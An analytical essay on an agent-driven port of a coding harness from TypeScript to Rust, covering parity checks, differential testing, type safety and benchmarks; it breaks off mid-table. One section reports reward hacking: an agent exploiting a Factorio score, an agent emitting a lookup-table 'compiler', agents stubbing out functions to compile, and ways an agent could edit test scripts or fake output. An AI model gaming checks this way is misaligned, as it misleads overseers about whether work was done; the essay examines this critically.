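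Multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong, so they probably exaggerate the problem. But Cuadron and Gupta saw something similar in code. All ten of their models failed on the same 16 percent of chains (about 45) at the first attempt. If the failures had been independent, all ten models would have been expected to fail on fewer than one chain.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of mixing reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the code alone, however, Claude in a fresh session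 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. Song worked alone and matched findings to errors automatically, so the numbers are rough.

Using another model was therefore a reasonable precaution, but its usefulness depended on how well that model reviewed Rust. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing which model it was.

### When more agents help

Adding agents works best when the pieces of a job are independent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) notes that larger teams do steadily better on short, self-contained tests, reaching 89 percent with five agents on HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises. But on long tasks where each action affects what comes next, the effort of coordinating and the spread of errors between agents dominate. The paper calls part of this a "coordination tax", which arises because each agent sees only its own portion of the work and must condense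 what it knows into messages.

A port avoids much of that overhead because agents can settle most disagreements about behavior by checking the old program, and the implementer, reviewer and verifier can all refer to the same written specification. New design decisions are harder, and the Rust version required many because the company reorganized the code while translating it. For example, an agent could not tell from the TypeScript which crate a new function belonged in.

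Errors can still spread through a chain of agents if only the agent that delegated the work learns of a failure. Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the result of a check straight to the subagent that has to act on it. Prime Intellect's process returns the findings to the implementer, although Prime Agent lets a reviewer message the implementer directly only if both have the same parent.

### What people did

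The company wanted agents to do the port with as little human intervention as possible, so people's main job was to set up the automatic checks. The planner chose a check for each feature, but people had to make sure that agents could reliably compare the two versions. This was probably the most valuable human contribution. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a single outside message that a request had failed, followed by one chance to repair it, raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent.

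People also discussed priorities with the root agent during the port, and the bugs they found while using the new version guided later fixes. They presumably still reviewed some code, since the company reports only a reduction in human review.

The announcement doesn't state how many people took part, how many hours they spent, or who designed the new nine-crate structure. If people designed it, the agents had a much easier job than if they had to design it themselves.

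## How the Rust version was checked against the original

Testing a program means running it and deciding whether the result is right. The second step is usually harder, and Barr, Harman and colleagues call it the "test oracle problem" in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. An oracle is anything that supplies the correct answer. For new software, it is often a person who works out what the program should have done.

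An agent porting a program can check the new version by running both versions on any input and comparing the results, without knowing why the old program behaves as it does. An existing test suite can also help, as Willison (2026) notes of the Bun port, but it covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

### Differential testing

Differential testing means giving two programs the same input and looking for differences. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital used it to test C compilers. A script generated random C programs, passed each one to several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler crashed or produced different output from the rest, the script saved that program for a person to examine. Nearly all the tests found nothing, but computer time was cheap enough that the engineers could run millions of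 them.

McKeeman expected the method to suit cases where a new program replaces an old one. Disagreements are also simpler to resolve in a port because the original is right by definition, whereas someone comparing two compilers has to work out which is wrong.

Several of McKeeman's practical problems also apply to a coding harness:

- Random input is mostly useless. A compiler rejects random characters at once, so the engineers had to work up to generating complete programs that resembled real ones. Random keystrokes would not get far into Prime Agent either.
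- Two programs can differ without either being wrong. The engineers printed only a few digits of decimal numbers, because they did not care about rounding.
- Testers forget that settings are input. The first time the engineers generated random compiler options, they found that a compiler could not compile its own files.

Newer systems for translating C into Rust use a language model. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes one that compiles the model's Rust code, then runs both versions on generated inputs for a fixed time. If an input produces different results, the system sends the Rust code back to the model to fix. If no difference appears in that time, the two versions may still differ on inputs that weren't tested.

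### The earlier work behind the checks

Thomas and colleagues write that their set-up was similar to previous work on automatic Rust translation. They probably mean *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), since Seth Karten co-wrote both and the methods are alike. In that project, coding agents sped up simulators for training game-playing AI by rewriting them. These included a Game Boy emulator, which went from about 26,000 lines of C to 2,500 lines of Rust, and a Pokémon battle simulator of more than 100,000 lines of TypeScript, which the agent rewrote for graphics chips. People wrote the instructions and designed the tests, and the agents wrote all the code.

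The tests had four levels:

1. Test each component alone.
2. Test components together.
3. Run whole games in both versions with the same random numbers and the same moves, and compare every step.
4. Train a player in one version and see whether it does equally well in the other.

The third level checks whether two simulators agree at every step, which would make them the same for practical purposes, but it may not show the agent where a fault is. When Karten and colleagues used only that level on a simulated running robot, the agent had still not succeeded after 42 rounds of repairs. A wrong sign in one force made the whole run drift, and the agent could not locate the fault, so it kept rewriting other parts. With all the levels in place, a small test of the forces exposed the mistake immediately, and the agent finished in five rounds.

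Prime Intellect's checks could help locate faults in the same way. If the screens differ but the saved transcripts match, the fault is probably in the code that draws the screen.

Karten and colleagues also warn that programs with unpredictable outside dependencies, such as network calls, may need extra work. A coding harness calls a model over the network at almost every step, and the model seldom gives the same answer twice. Prime Intellect avoided this problem by connecting both versions to a scripted model, which returns fixed replies. Any remaining difference must come from the harness or the machine it runs on.

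### The four checks

| Check | Input | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | The same user actions and scripted replies in both versions | What each version draws on the screen |
| Harness | The same run | Saved transcripts, and requests to the model provider |
| Protocol | Every type of message in the daemon protocol | The Rust implementation and the TypeScript one |
| Features | Each component of the TypeScript product | An agent's reading of what the Rust version has |

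The terminal test suite takes frames from both versions and marks the cells that differ. A frame is the whole terminal window at one moment, a grid of cells that each hold one character and its colors. According to Thomas and colleagues, the flows the suite covers include launching the program, opening menus, running tools, compacting a conversation, resuming a session and recovering from a crash.

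Suppose the Rust version leaves out one space in a menu:

```
/compact   Shorten the history
/compact  Shorten the history
```

Everything after the missing space moves one cell to the left, so the tool marks 20 cells as different. If the Rust version dropped a minus sign in front of a number, the tool might mark only one. The check is good at finding differences, but the number of marked cells is a poor measure of how serious a difference is.

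Cells that show a clock, a random session name or a spinning progress symbol will rarely match between two runs, even when both versions work correctly, so the test has to fix these values in advance or ignore them. Ignoring too much would also hide real faults, and the company does not explain what its comparison leaves out. The check also misses faults that never reach the screen, appear only between two frames, or occur only at window sizes the tests don't use.

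**The harness check.** The same runs also produce a session transcript, which is the history that Prime Agent saves to disk, and a record of the requests that each version sends to the model provider.

The requests matter because they contain all the information the model receives about the job. If the Rust version left out a paragraph of instructions, the screens could still look identical in every test, since the scripted model gives the same reply whatever it receives, but a real model might behave differently. Comparing the requests catches the missing paragraph.

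This check can't test how the harness handles replies that are not in the script. Real providers send errors, pause mid-sentence or drop connections. A scripted model can imitate these failures only if someone has thought of them.

The daemon protocol has a limited set of message types, so the protocol check could cover all of them, and Thomas and colleagues say it did. None of the other three checks could fully cover what it tested.

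But two versions can have all the same message types and still send messages in the wrong order, or send one twice. They can also have the same field but use it differently, for example if one numbers a session's messages from zero and the other from one.

Prime Intellect added a feature check because scripted flows could not cover the whole interface. Agents went through the TypeScript product's components and marked each one as matching, partial or missing in the Rust version.

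Thomas and colleagues write that they had "an objective check for every kind of parity", but only the first three checks are objective. In those, a program compares two records, and anyone can run it again. The fourth is an agent's opinion. Two agents might disagree about whether a component is "matching" or "partial", and an agent that has overlooked a keyboard shortcut in the old code will not notice that it is missing from the new code. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment showed that GLM-5.3 in particular tends to approve incorrect code.

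The audit was still worth doing because the scripted flows were likely to overlook missing commands, which are much easier to notice in an audit than rounding errors. An agent could also turn each finding into a new scripted flow, so that later checks for it would be objective. It is unclear whether the agents did this.

### How much such checks usually miss

The best evidence about checks of this kind is Hassnain's *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026). Hassnain took the published Rust output of eleven systems that translate C with language models, ran it and the original C on the same new inputs, and compared the results. Every system's output included faulty translations, with 160 separate defects in total. Of these, 93 caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary input.

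The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check as released had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the problem. Some examples:

| Program | Fault in the Rust version | Why the check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for hexagonal numbers | Gives 9 instead of 15 for the third number | One tool never reached the comparison, and the other had no saved inputs to replay |
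| `head`, which prints the start of a file | Loses the last part of some files | The test sent the output to a dummy device |
| Poker odds calculator | Answers "true" for every card | The test printed a failure but ended with a success code, and the check read only the code |
| Text buffer | Adds all of "hello" when asked to add one letter | None of the 14 tests used that function |

Checks that compared the full output caught differences when they ran an input that revealed them. When they missed a difference, it was nearly always because they had not run such an input. This is a good sign for Prime Intellect's method of comparing screens, transcripts and requests together, but its coverage is less certain because it depended on how many flows somebody had scripted.

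Mutation testing can measure coverage by planting bugs and counting how many the tests catch. Hassnain used it to evaluate the re-tests. On a group of standard command-line tools, 8,574 test cases caught only 20 percent of 1,892 planted bugs. Many of the missed bugs were in code that the tests never ran. On a small data-structure library, the tests caught 91 percent.

Prime Agent has many commands, options and screens, so it probably has more in common with the command-line tools than with the library. Thomas and colleagues do not report planting bugs in the Rust version, which would have been an easy way to test how reliable the first three checks were. Such a test would have been unusual, since only one of the 34 translation systems in Hassnain's survey had its check tested on translations known to be wrong.

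Most of the programs in that study were small, and C has different pitfalls from TypeScript, so the defect rates don't apply to Prime Agent. Hassnain also used Claude to help sort the defects, although its sorting mostly matched a human check of a small sample.

### A bug that would pass all four

Prime Agent lets a user open the same session in two windows, because the daemon runs the session and each window only connects to it. Suppose a session has 40 messages and is open in window A when the user opens it in window B as well. The daemon has to send B the existing messages and add B to the list of windows that receive new ones. In this hypothetical bug, things happen in the following order:

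1. The daemon copies the 40 messages for B.
2. The model finishes a reply. The daemon saves it as message 41 and sends it to every window on the list, which so far means only A.
3. The daemon adds B to the list.
4. Message 42 arrives, and both windows receive it.

Window B never shows message 41. The user may read message 42 without the explanation that came before it.

The TypeScript version could have avoided this bug by accident. TypeScript programs normally run one piece of code at a time, so if steps 1 and 3 are in the same piece, no other piece can run between them. A Rust daemon can run several pieces at once on different processor cores, so an agent could keep the same steps in the same order and still create a bug that the original did not have. Rust's compiler would reject code that let two threads change the list at the same time without protection, but it would miss this bug because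 each step is safe by itself and the problem only arises when another thread acts between them.

The terminal check would pass if its flows used only one window, or opened the second while nothing was happening. The harness check would pass because the transcript on disk contains all 42 messages and the model received the right requests. The protocol check would pass because every message is correctly formed. An agent doing the audit would see that both versions support a second window and that their code follows the same steps, so it would mark the component as matching.

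Even a test written for this situation would usually pass. If the gap lasts 50 millionths of a second and 20 updates arrive every second, the chance of an update falling into the gap is 50/1,000,000 × 20, or 1 in 1,000. The test would have to run about 3,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once. But if users opened a second window 10,000 times a day, an update would be lost about ten of those times.

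Much simpler bugs can also go unnoticed in a flow that nobody scripted. TypeScript's usual function for reading a whole number turns "30s" into 30, while Rust's rejects the text. If a user has written "30s" as a time limit in a settings file, the old version works but the new one may fail to start. A test that uses "30" would not reveal the difference. In one of the eleven systems, Hassnain found that about half of the 57 defects involved reading numbers differently from the original.

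### What internal use found

Prime Intellect found most of the remaining bugs by using the Rust version internally. This fits McKeeman's observation in *Differential Testing for Software* that testing is "always incomplete" and that the traditional way to get unexpected input is to let university students use the program.

Staff use Prime Agent all day, with real models, slow networks, unusual terminal settings and sessions that stay open for days. They play a similar role to the well-trained player in the final level of Karten and colleagues' method. A better player makes a better test because it gets into situations that random moves never reach.

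Agents fixed whatever the automatic checks caught before merging each change, so the bugs that remained had to be ones the checks had missed. Those bugs therefore don't show that the checks worked badly. Judging the checks would require knowing how many bugs they caught and how many they missed, and the company gives neither number.

The follow-up work included adding missing features, which is more informative because the audit was meant to find them. Either the agents overlooked some, or they listed them correctly and the company left them for later.

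The company also used records of real Prime Agent sessions to sort through bugs. Replaying such records through both versions would have been a good way to test flows that nobody had thought to script. It would also have kept the test inputs close to real use, which was the last and hardest of McKeeman's steps in improving random tests. The announcement mentions the records only when discussing bugs and performance, so they may not have been used in the parity checks.

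### Passing a check without doing the job

Coverage gaps are accidental, but an agent can also pass a check in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

For example, Prime Agent cheated at Factorio despite reminders not to. According to Prime Intellect, the agent at first raised its production score honestly, by saving good factory layouts as reusable skills. But the score was a weighted average of the materials it made and did not depend on where they came from. Once the agent found a way to get resources without working for them, it saved that method as a skill too.

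In its later technical report, Prime Intellect calls this the central safety failure of letting the agent revise its own skills. The report recommends giving agents only the commands they need, checking the game state independently, and keeping records so that people can undo bad revisions. The Rust project partly followed the second recommendation by having a separate verifier run the checks in a fresh sandbox.

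The problem also occurs outside Prime Agent. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested a group of models, including GLM-5.3, and found that nearly all of them sometimes looked for an existing answer to hard problems instead of working one out. In a port, however, consulting the existing answer is part of the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading passing tests can be. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each task had visible tests that checked each feature alone, which the agent could run as often as it liked, and hidden tests that combined the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

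The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The agents passed almost all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. On tasks of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. On tasks of over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table that matched the test inputs to the expected answers.

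Zhao and colleagues seem too harsh in counting the whole gap as reward hacking. An agent that writes two features honestly but fails to make them work together has written a bug, which most people would not call cheating. Size also accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. But for a company that wants to cut back on human review, it hardly matters whether a misleading pass comes from cheating or poor work.

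### When comparison is harder to game

One reasonable reply to this worry is that a running program is a much better check than a list of tests. The compiler that was really a lookup table worked because the test inputs were fixed and known. With the original program available, a tester can invent a new input at any time and get the right answer at once. No table can hold every possible input, so the easiest way to match the original everywhere is to do what it does.

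The reply holds only if the tester uses new inputs. Prime Intellect's terminal and harness checks used scripted flows, and the agents measured their progress with these checks, so they could presumably run the same flows repeatedly while they worked. For an agent that can do this, the flows are a fixed list of tests, even though the answers come from a program. Keeping some flows back until the end would have solved this, but few translation projects do so. Of the 25 systems in Hassnain's survey that used test inputs to guide repairs, only six reported results on inputs that the repairs had not used.

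It also matters who controls the comparison. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing the expected results as one way coding agents game their tests. Agents can't easily do that when the expected result comes live from the old program, but they could change the script or add a cell to the comparison's ignore list. A fresh sandbox doesn't help if the altered test is part of the pull request. To prevent this, the verifier would have to take its tests from a copy that the implementer couldn't edit.

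Another way to cheat, specific to ports, is to have the new program secretly start the old one, pass it the user's keystrokes and display its output. The new program would then pass every comparison with the original. Prime Intellect would soon have noticed this, because it measured memory use, and running both programs takes more memory than running the original alone.

There is no sign that agents gamed the checks in the Rust project. They had less reason to than the agent in Factorio, since they could read the original code, and translating it was probably easier than faking the output of an interactive program. A block of stored screens would also look very odd to the reviewer of a pull request. The code is open, so outsiders can look for signs of cheating themselves.

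### Copying the original's mistakes

A faithful port reproduces the original's bugs, and comparing the two versions doesn't reveal them because both behave the same way. If an agent fixes one of these bugs, the comparison fails. Hassnain had to count 12 cases as defects because the Rust version followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code. One of them was an error in the C code that the Rust version didn't have.

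Copying the original's bugs is usually a sensible tradeoff. Users get used to a program's oddities, and some write scripts that depend on them. If bugs were fixed during the translation, nobody could tell at a glance whether a difference between the two versions was a mistake or an improvement, so it is easier to copy everything first and fix the bugs afterward.

Prime Intellect did not copy everything, however. Thomas and colleagues list a more consistent daemon protocol among the benefits of the rewrite, although they also checked that the protocol matched the old version's. Either the agents made those improvements after the checks had passed, or the checks allowed for exceptions. For each exception, a person or an agent has to decide what the correct behavior is, because the old program can no longer be used as the reference. The same is true of the new Windows version wherever Windows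 behaves differently from the systems that the TypeScript version ran on.

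## What moving from TypeScript to Rust changed in the program

Thomas and colleagues say TypeScript helped them ship Prime Agent quickly, but they have four complaints about it. Its types are optional and disappear when the program runs. Errors are thrown as exceptions, which the compiler does not track. Heavy computation and keyboard input compete for a single event loop. Every process also carries a JavaScript runtime, including a garbage collector that finds and frees unused memory.

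### Types and errors

A type says what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. The TypeScript compiler checks the types and then removes them, so the running program may not notice when data from outside doesn't fit. Suppose a model provider reports how many tokens a reply used:

```
const usage = JSON.parse(reply) as { tokens: number };
const total = usage.tokens + 50;
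```

The word `as` makes the compiler treat `tokens` as a number. If the provider sends 1200 in quotation marks, it is text, and adding 50 to it joins the two values. The program doesn't crash, but the total is "120050" instead of 1250.

A Rust program would normally read the same reply like this:

```
#[derive(Deserialize)]
struct Usage { tokens: u64 }

let usage: Usage = serde_json::from_str(&reply)?;
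```

`u64` means a whole number. Rust's types mostly disappear from the finished program too. But the top line generates code that checks the data against the types and returns an error if `tokens` is text. TypeScript has libraries for such checks, but programmers have to remember to use them.

In TypeScript, the declaration of a function that loads a session shows that it returns a `Session`, but not that it throws an exception if the file is damaged. An exception that no caller catches can end the process. The Rust function would return a `Result<Session, LoadError>`, which holds either a session or an error, and the caller can't use the session without deciding what to do about the error. Putting a question mark after the call passes any error up to the next caller. A programmer can write `.unwrap()` instead, which crashes the program on any error, but that choice is visible in the code.

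`Result` is an enum, a type with a fixed list of possibilities. Prime Agent's sessions are running, idle or inactive, so a Rust program could choose a label for each like this:

```
match status {
    Status::Running => "working",
    Status::Idle => "waiting",
    Status::Inactive => "on disk",
}
```

If an agent later adds a `Failed` status, the program won't compile until the agent handles it here and in every similar place. A catch-all line at the end would switch this check off. TypeScript can do the same check, but only where the programmer sets it up.

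### One event loop or many threads

A JavaScript runtime puts keystrokes, network replies and other events in a queue and handles them one at a time. This works well for a program that mostly waits, but if parsing a long session takes 400 milliseconds, a key pressed at the start has no effect until parsing ends. In the daemon, the same delay can hold up every open session.

In the TypeScript version of Prime Agent, a slow job on the event loop could hold up other sessions. *prime-agent v0.2.0*, a release note from before the rewrite, reports that Prime Intellect moved session loading off the event loop "so big sessions no longer freeze others" and made loading time proportional to the length of the session. Both fixes were in TypeScript, so the company could work around the event loop without changing languages, but somebody had to notice each slow job and move it.

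A Rust program can run several threads at once on different processor cores, all using the same memory, which creates new risks. For example, Rust's `Rc` type lets several parts of a program share a value. It counts those parts and frees the value when the count reaches zero. If two threads each add one to the count at the same moment, both may read 2 and write 3 instead of 4. The program could then free the value while one part is still using it.

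Rust prevents this with two labels. `Send` marks types that can move to another thread, and `Sync` marks types that threads can share. `Rc` has neither, so the compiler rejects this code:

```
let history = Rc::new(load_history());
thread::spawn(move || draw(&history));
```

Rust's compiler uses the `Send` and `Sync` traits to reject code that shares data between threads unsafely. If the cause is an `Rc`, replacing it with `Arc`, which has a slightly slower but thread-safe counter, normally fixes the error. The TypeScript version hardly needed this protection because its code ran one piece at a time. The checks make it much less risky to use threads in a daemon that has to stream replies, run tools and pass messages at the same time.

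### Memory without a garbage collector

Each JavaScript process loads an engine that interprets the code, compiles the most frequently run parts while the program runs, and frees unused memory. Prime Agent runs each session in its own worker process, so a user with ten sessions open loads the engine more than ten times.

The Rust compiler produces machine code in advance and works out where to free memory. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of use. Passing a value to a function can transfer ownership:

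```
let draft = read_draft();
send(draft);
save(draft);   // rejected: send now owns the draft
```

The programmer can fix this by passing `send` a reference to the draft. Rules called lifetimes ensure that no reference outlasts the value it points to.

Thomas and colleagues attribute most of their savings in memory and startup time to native code without a garbage collector. They also list ownership and lifetimes among the features that rule out whole classes of bugs. This is less convincing for a program that came from TypeScript, because a garbage collector already prevents the worst of these bugs, which involve using memory after freeing it. Bun's creator, Jarred, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun had many such bugs before its port, but it was written in Zig, where programmers manage memory themselves. In Prime Agent, ownership mainly lets Rust manage memory without a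 collector, though ownership also stops one part of the program from changing data while another part is reading it.

### What the compiler lets through

A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. *RustAssure* (2025), which describes a system for testing language models' translations of C into Rust, gives two examples. One function was supposed to split text such as `option=value` into a name and a value. The translation left out the step that moves past the equals sign, so it returned `option=` as the name. Another function, from a library for reading tables, was supposed to set a block size every time, but the translation set it only if the old size was not zero.

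The compiler can't detect a misread specification either. If a planner wrote that session titles may have up to 60 characters when the limit was 40, the Rust code would still compile and enforce the wrong limit.

Threads can also deadlock. Suppose one thread has locked the list of sessions and needs the message queue, while another has locked the queue and needs the list. Each waits forever for the other to release its lock, and the Rust compiler doesn't detect the problem.

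Rust's compiler would probably have missed most of the bugs fixed in the TypeScript version of Prime Agent. Prime Intellect's *prime-agent v0.3.0* lists eight groups of these fixes. Prime Agent had sometimes repeated the first token of a reply, brought back sessions that someone had stopped on purpose, and let old heartbeats reopen archived sessions. The daemon had also discarded a snapshot while still sending it, which seems to be the only listed bug that Rust's ownership rules might have prevented. Most of the others are mistakes about what the program should do and when, and they would still compile in Rust.

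Rust's guarantees have gaps. Programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe` to do things the compiler can't check, which is often necessary when calling a library written in C. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used agents to find faults in Rust wrappers around such libraries. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) examines bugs that make the compiler accept programs it should reject. For a coding harness, ordinary logic errors are probably a much bigger problem than faulty wrappers or compiler bugs.

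### Do strict compilers suit agents?

Thomas and colleagues argue that compile-time checks matter "when agents write most of the code". They also run Clippy, a tool that flags questionable Rust code, on its "pedantic" setting, which they say adds hundreds of checks.

Love (2025), in *How Rust's Compiler Catches What Coding Agents Get Wrong*, makes a similar case from experience. Agents write plausible code that doesn't work, lose track of logic spread across files and leave unused code behind. In looser languages, these mistakes often appear only when the program runs. A compiler can report many of them at once, with a file and line number and without a model, which is valuable when the alternative is a reviewer as lenient as GLM-5.3.

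There is good evidence that type checking helps models write code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) prevented a model from breaking type rules as it wrote. Compilation errors fell by 75 percent on one set of exercises and 52 percent on another, and more of the programs worked. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* found that agents' typed code needed somewhat fewer later fixes than their Python code, although the differences could be due to chance and the choice of model mattered far more.

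In both cases, however, the typed language was TypeScript. The results support using types, which Prime Agent already did, but provide little evidence about whether Rust's stricter rules help.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) does include Rust, along with Python, Java and OCaml. These are its results for three models:

| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in Rust | Median output tokens, Python | Median output tokens, Rust |
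|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 84% | 86% | 11,099 | 15,014 |
| Qwen | 84% | 84% | 2,830 | 4,045 |
| GLM | 100% | 97% | 861 | 1,679 |

The models solved about as many tasks in Rust as in Python, but the median attempt in Rust produced 35 to 95 percent more output. On this evidence, a strict compiler does not make agents more successful. But these tasks were small, and compiler checks should help most in a large program, where an agent can't see everything its change might break.

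Agents can also get code to compile without solving the problem. During the Bun port, agents assigned to make the code compile replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. Later, when the code passed the type checks without such workarounds, the program still crashed at startup. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) warns that a model may also misinterpret an error message, because the message may point away from the real cause.

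Jarred argues that "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide". Kelley, Zig's creator, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that this is a false choice between a style guide and a language feature. His objection also applies to Prime Agent. Prime Intellect could have gotten many of the same safeguards without a port by using TypeScript's strictest settings, banning untyped values and checking all incoming data. Those measures would not have reduced memory use as the port did, though, so performance is the stronger reason for choosing Rust. The compiler probably helped the agents mainly by rejecting broken code before it reached a reviewer or a parity check.

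### The new structure

The Rust version has nine crates, and Cargo forbids circular dependencies between them. The terminal interface depends on the shared types, for example, so an agent can't make the shared types depend on the terminal interface. Files within a crate can still depend on each other in a circle.

The largest source file has about 2,500 lines, down from about 15,000 in TypeScript. File size matters more to agents than to people because a model has to process the text it has read again at every later step. At a guess of ten tokens per line, reading the old file would take 150,000 tokens and reading the new one 25,000. An agent can search a long file and read only part of it, but it may miss something important. Smaller files also make it less likely that two agents working in parallel will edit the same one.

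None of these changes required Rust, since TypeScript projects can also have small files and separate packages, and other tools can forbid circular imports. But splitting up a 15,000-line file is tedious and changes nothing users can see, so teams tend to put it off. The port was a good time to do it because the agents had to rewrite every file anyway.

The TypeScript version already had a form of session crash isolation, which Thomas and colleagues also list as a benefit of the rewrite. It came from the worker processes that Prime Intellect introduced in version 0.3.0. The operating system keeps processes separate whatever language they are written in, so a crash in one worker need not affect another.

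The rewrite may have given each session its own process. The old release note describes one worker for each tree of sessions, while the announcement describes "a worker process per session". If both descriptions are exact, a crash in one subagent used to endanger every agent in its tree and no longer does. That would be a real improvement for a root agent with a hundred subagents, but it would come from the redesign rather than from Rust. If "session" is shorthand for the whole tree, little has changed.

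Prime Agent had not supported Windows, but TypeScript was not the reason, since JavaScript runtimes already work there. A harness has to start and stop other programs, control a terminal and connect its processes, and Windows handles all of these differently from macOS and Linux. Clearer boundaries between the crates should make it easier to confine the code for those differences to a few places.

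### The part that is still Python

Each session, including each subagent's, still needs its own Python kernel, and rewriting the harness in Rust does not reduce the kernel's memory use. If a session's harness process and kernel each used 100 megabytes, for example, cutting the harness process's memory use by 80 percent would reduce the session's total by only 40 percent.

While the program was still written in TypeScript, Prime Intellect had already found other ways to limit the kernels' memory use and the delay they caused at startup. According to *prime-agent v0.0.1*, the first version restarted the kernel after each compaction to free its memory. A later note, *prime-agent v0.0.10*, reports that the program no longer had to wait for the kernel during startup.

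The Rust compiler doesn't check the Python that a model writes in the kernel to start subagents or edit files. Mistakes in that code still appear only when it runs.

### OpenAI's earlier move

OpenAI moved its terminal coding agent, Codex CLI, from TypeScript to Rust before Prime Intellect did the same with Prime Agent. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025 and chose TypeScript to develop it quickly, according to *The codex-rs Architecture* (2026). Heise online's *Security and performance* reports that within a few months the company announced the switch to Rust under the title "Codex CLI is Going Native".

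Codex maintainer Fouad Matin gave four reasons for moving to Rust. Users would no longer have to install Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Codex could use the security features of macOS and Linux more directly, and it would need less memory without a garbage collector. A new protocol would also let developers extend it in other languages. Techzine reports that OpenAI planned to keep fixing bugs in the TypeScript version until the Rust version matched it. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, the Rust version was the default by March 2026 and had features that the TypeScript version never supported.

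The argument about memory applies equally to Prime Agent. The argument about installation applies only partly, because Prime Agent no longer needs a JavaScript runtime but still has to set up Python for its kernels. GitHub has since moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust as well, in an 800,000-line port that Toub (2026) describes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. By October 2026, Rust was a fairly conventional choice for a coding harness.

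## What the startup and memory benchmarks measure

Thomas and colleagues compared the TypeScript and Rust versions of Prime Agent in fresh sandboxes, each with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A scripted model supplied the replies without running inference, so the results depend only on the harness and the machine.

| Measure | TypeScript | Rust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start until the program accepts input | 736.1 ms | 51.9 ms | 14 times faster |
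| Memory of all processes, with a 10 MiB session | 1,130.0 MB | 237.3 MB | 79% less |

A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second, and a mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte (MB). A 10 MiB session is long. At four characters per token, it would hold about 2.6 million tokens, more than twice what GLM-5.3 can process at once, though part of any saved session is bookkeeping data.

In shorter posts about the release, the company gives slightly different figures, saying the Rust version is about 13 times faster and uses 83 percent less memory at startup. The memory figures describe different situations, because a program that has just started may not have loaded a long session. If loading the session added about 54 MB to each version's memory use, startup memory would have fallen from about 1,076 to 183 MB, and both percentages would be right. The speed figures could come from separate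 runs, since the ratio would round to 13 if the Rust version had taken only 3 ms longer.

### Startup time

A startup benchmark can stop timing when the program prints something, draws its window or accepts input. *abstract-cli 0.1.9*, a report from the developer of a rival harness, measures startup as the time to run a program with the option `--version`, which prints the version number and exits. A harness can do that without starting a daemon or drawing a window, so the result is a poor indication of how soon anyone can use it.

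The 51.9 ms startup time probably leaves out some of the work Prime Agent has to do before it can run the model's first line of code. Prime Agent had already stopped waiting for its Python kernel at startup before the rewrite, so a user may be typing while Python is still loading. This design is sensible because typing a request usually takes longer than loading the kernel.

The daemon is usually still running when someone opens a new window, so many launches only have to connect to it and are not cold starts. On a personal computer, a cold start should happen mainly after a reboot, an update or a crash. The first launch in a new sandbox is always cold, so the cold-start measurement fits the way Prime Intellect runs agents better than the way most people do.

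A typical startup time also doesn't show how slow the slowest starts can be. In a comparison by Rivet, which makes software for running agents, between its product and E2B's sandboxes, half of the E2B sandboxes started within 440 ms, but the slowest 1 percent took at least 3,150 ms. Someone who starts a new sandbox for every task may therefore wait longer for the sandbox than for either version of Prime Agent.

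### Memory

Resident memory, or RSS, is the physical memory that a process occupies. Most of Prime Agent runs outside the window process, in processes such as the daemon and a worker, so Thomas and colleagues report the total for the process tree.

Adding up RSS across processes counts shared memory more than once. When several processes run the same program, the operating system normally keeps one copy of its code for all of them, but RSS includes that copy in every process. If three processes share 50 MB of a JavaScript engine, the total includes 150 MB for it. This probably inflates the TypeScript figure more than the Rust one, but double counting can't explain much of the gain, because taking 100 MB off the TypeScript figure would still leave a reduction of 77 percent. Proportional set size, which is available on Linux, is a better measure for such totals because it divides shared memory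 among the processes that use it.

A process tree can also omit a daemon that has detached from the window if the tool builds the tree by following each process to the ones it started. Whoever runs the test then has to add the daemon separately.

The timing of the reading also matters, especially for the TypeScript version, because a reading just before a garbage collection can be much higher than one just after. Rivet forces the collector to run twice before it takes a baseline. This shows how much memory a program needs, but users don't normally force collections, so an unforced reading may be closer to what they experience.

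The largest uncertainty is the Python kernel, which the rewrite left alone. The Rust total probably includes it, because 237.3 MB is a lot for a compiled program that has loaded 10 MiB of text. Suppose a kernel takes 80 MB:

| | TypeScript | Rust | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
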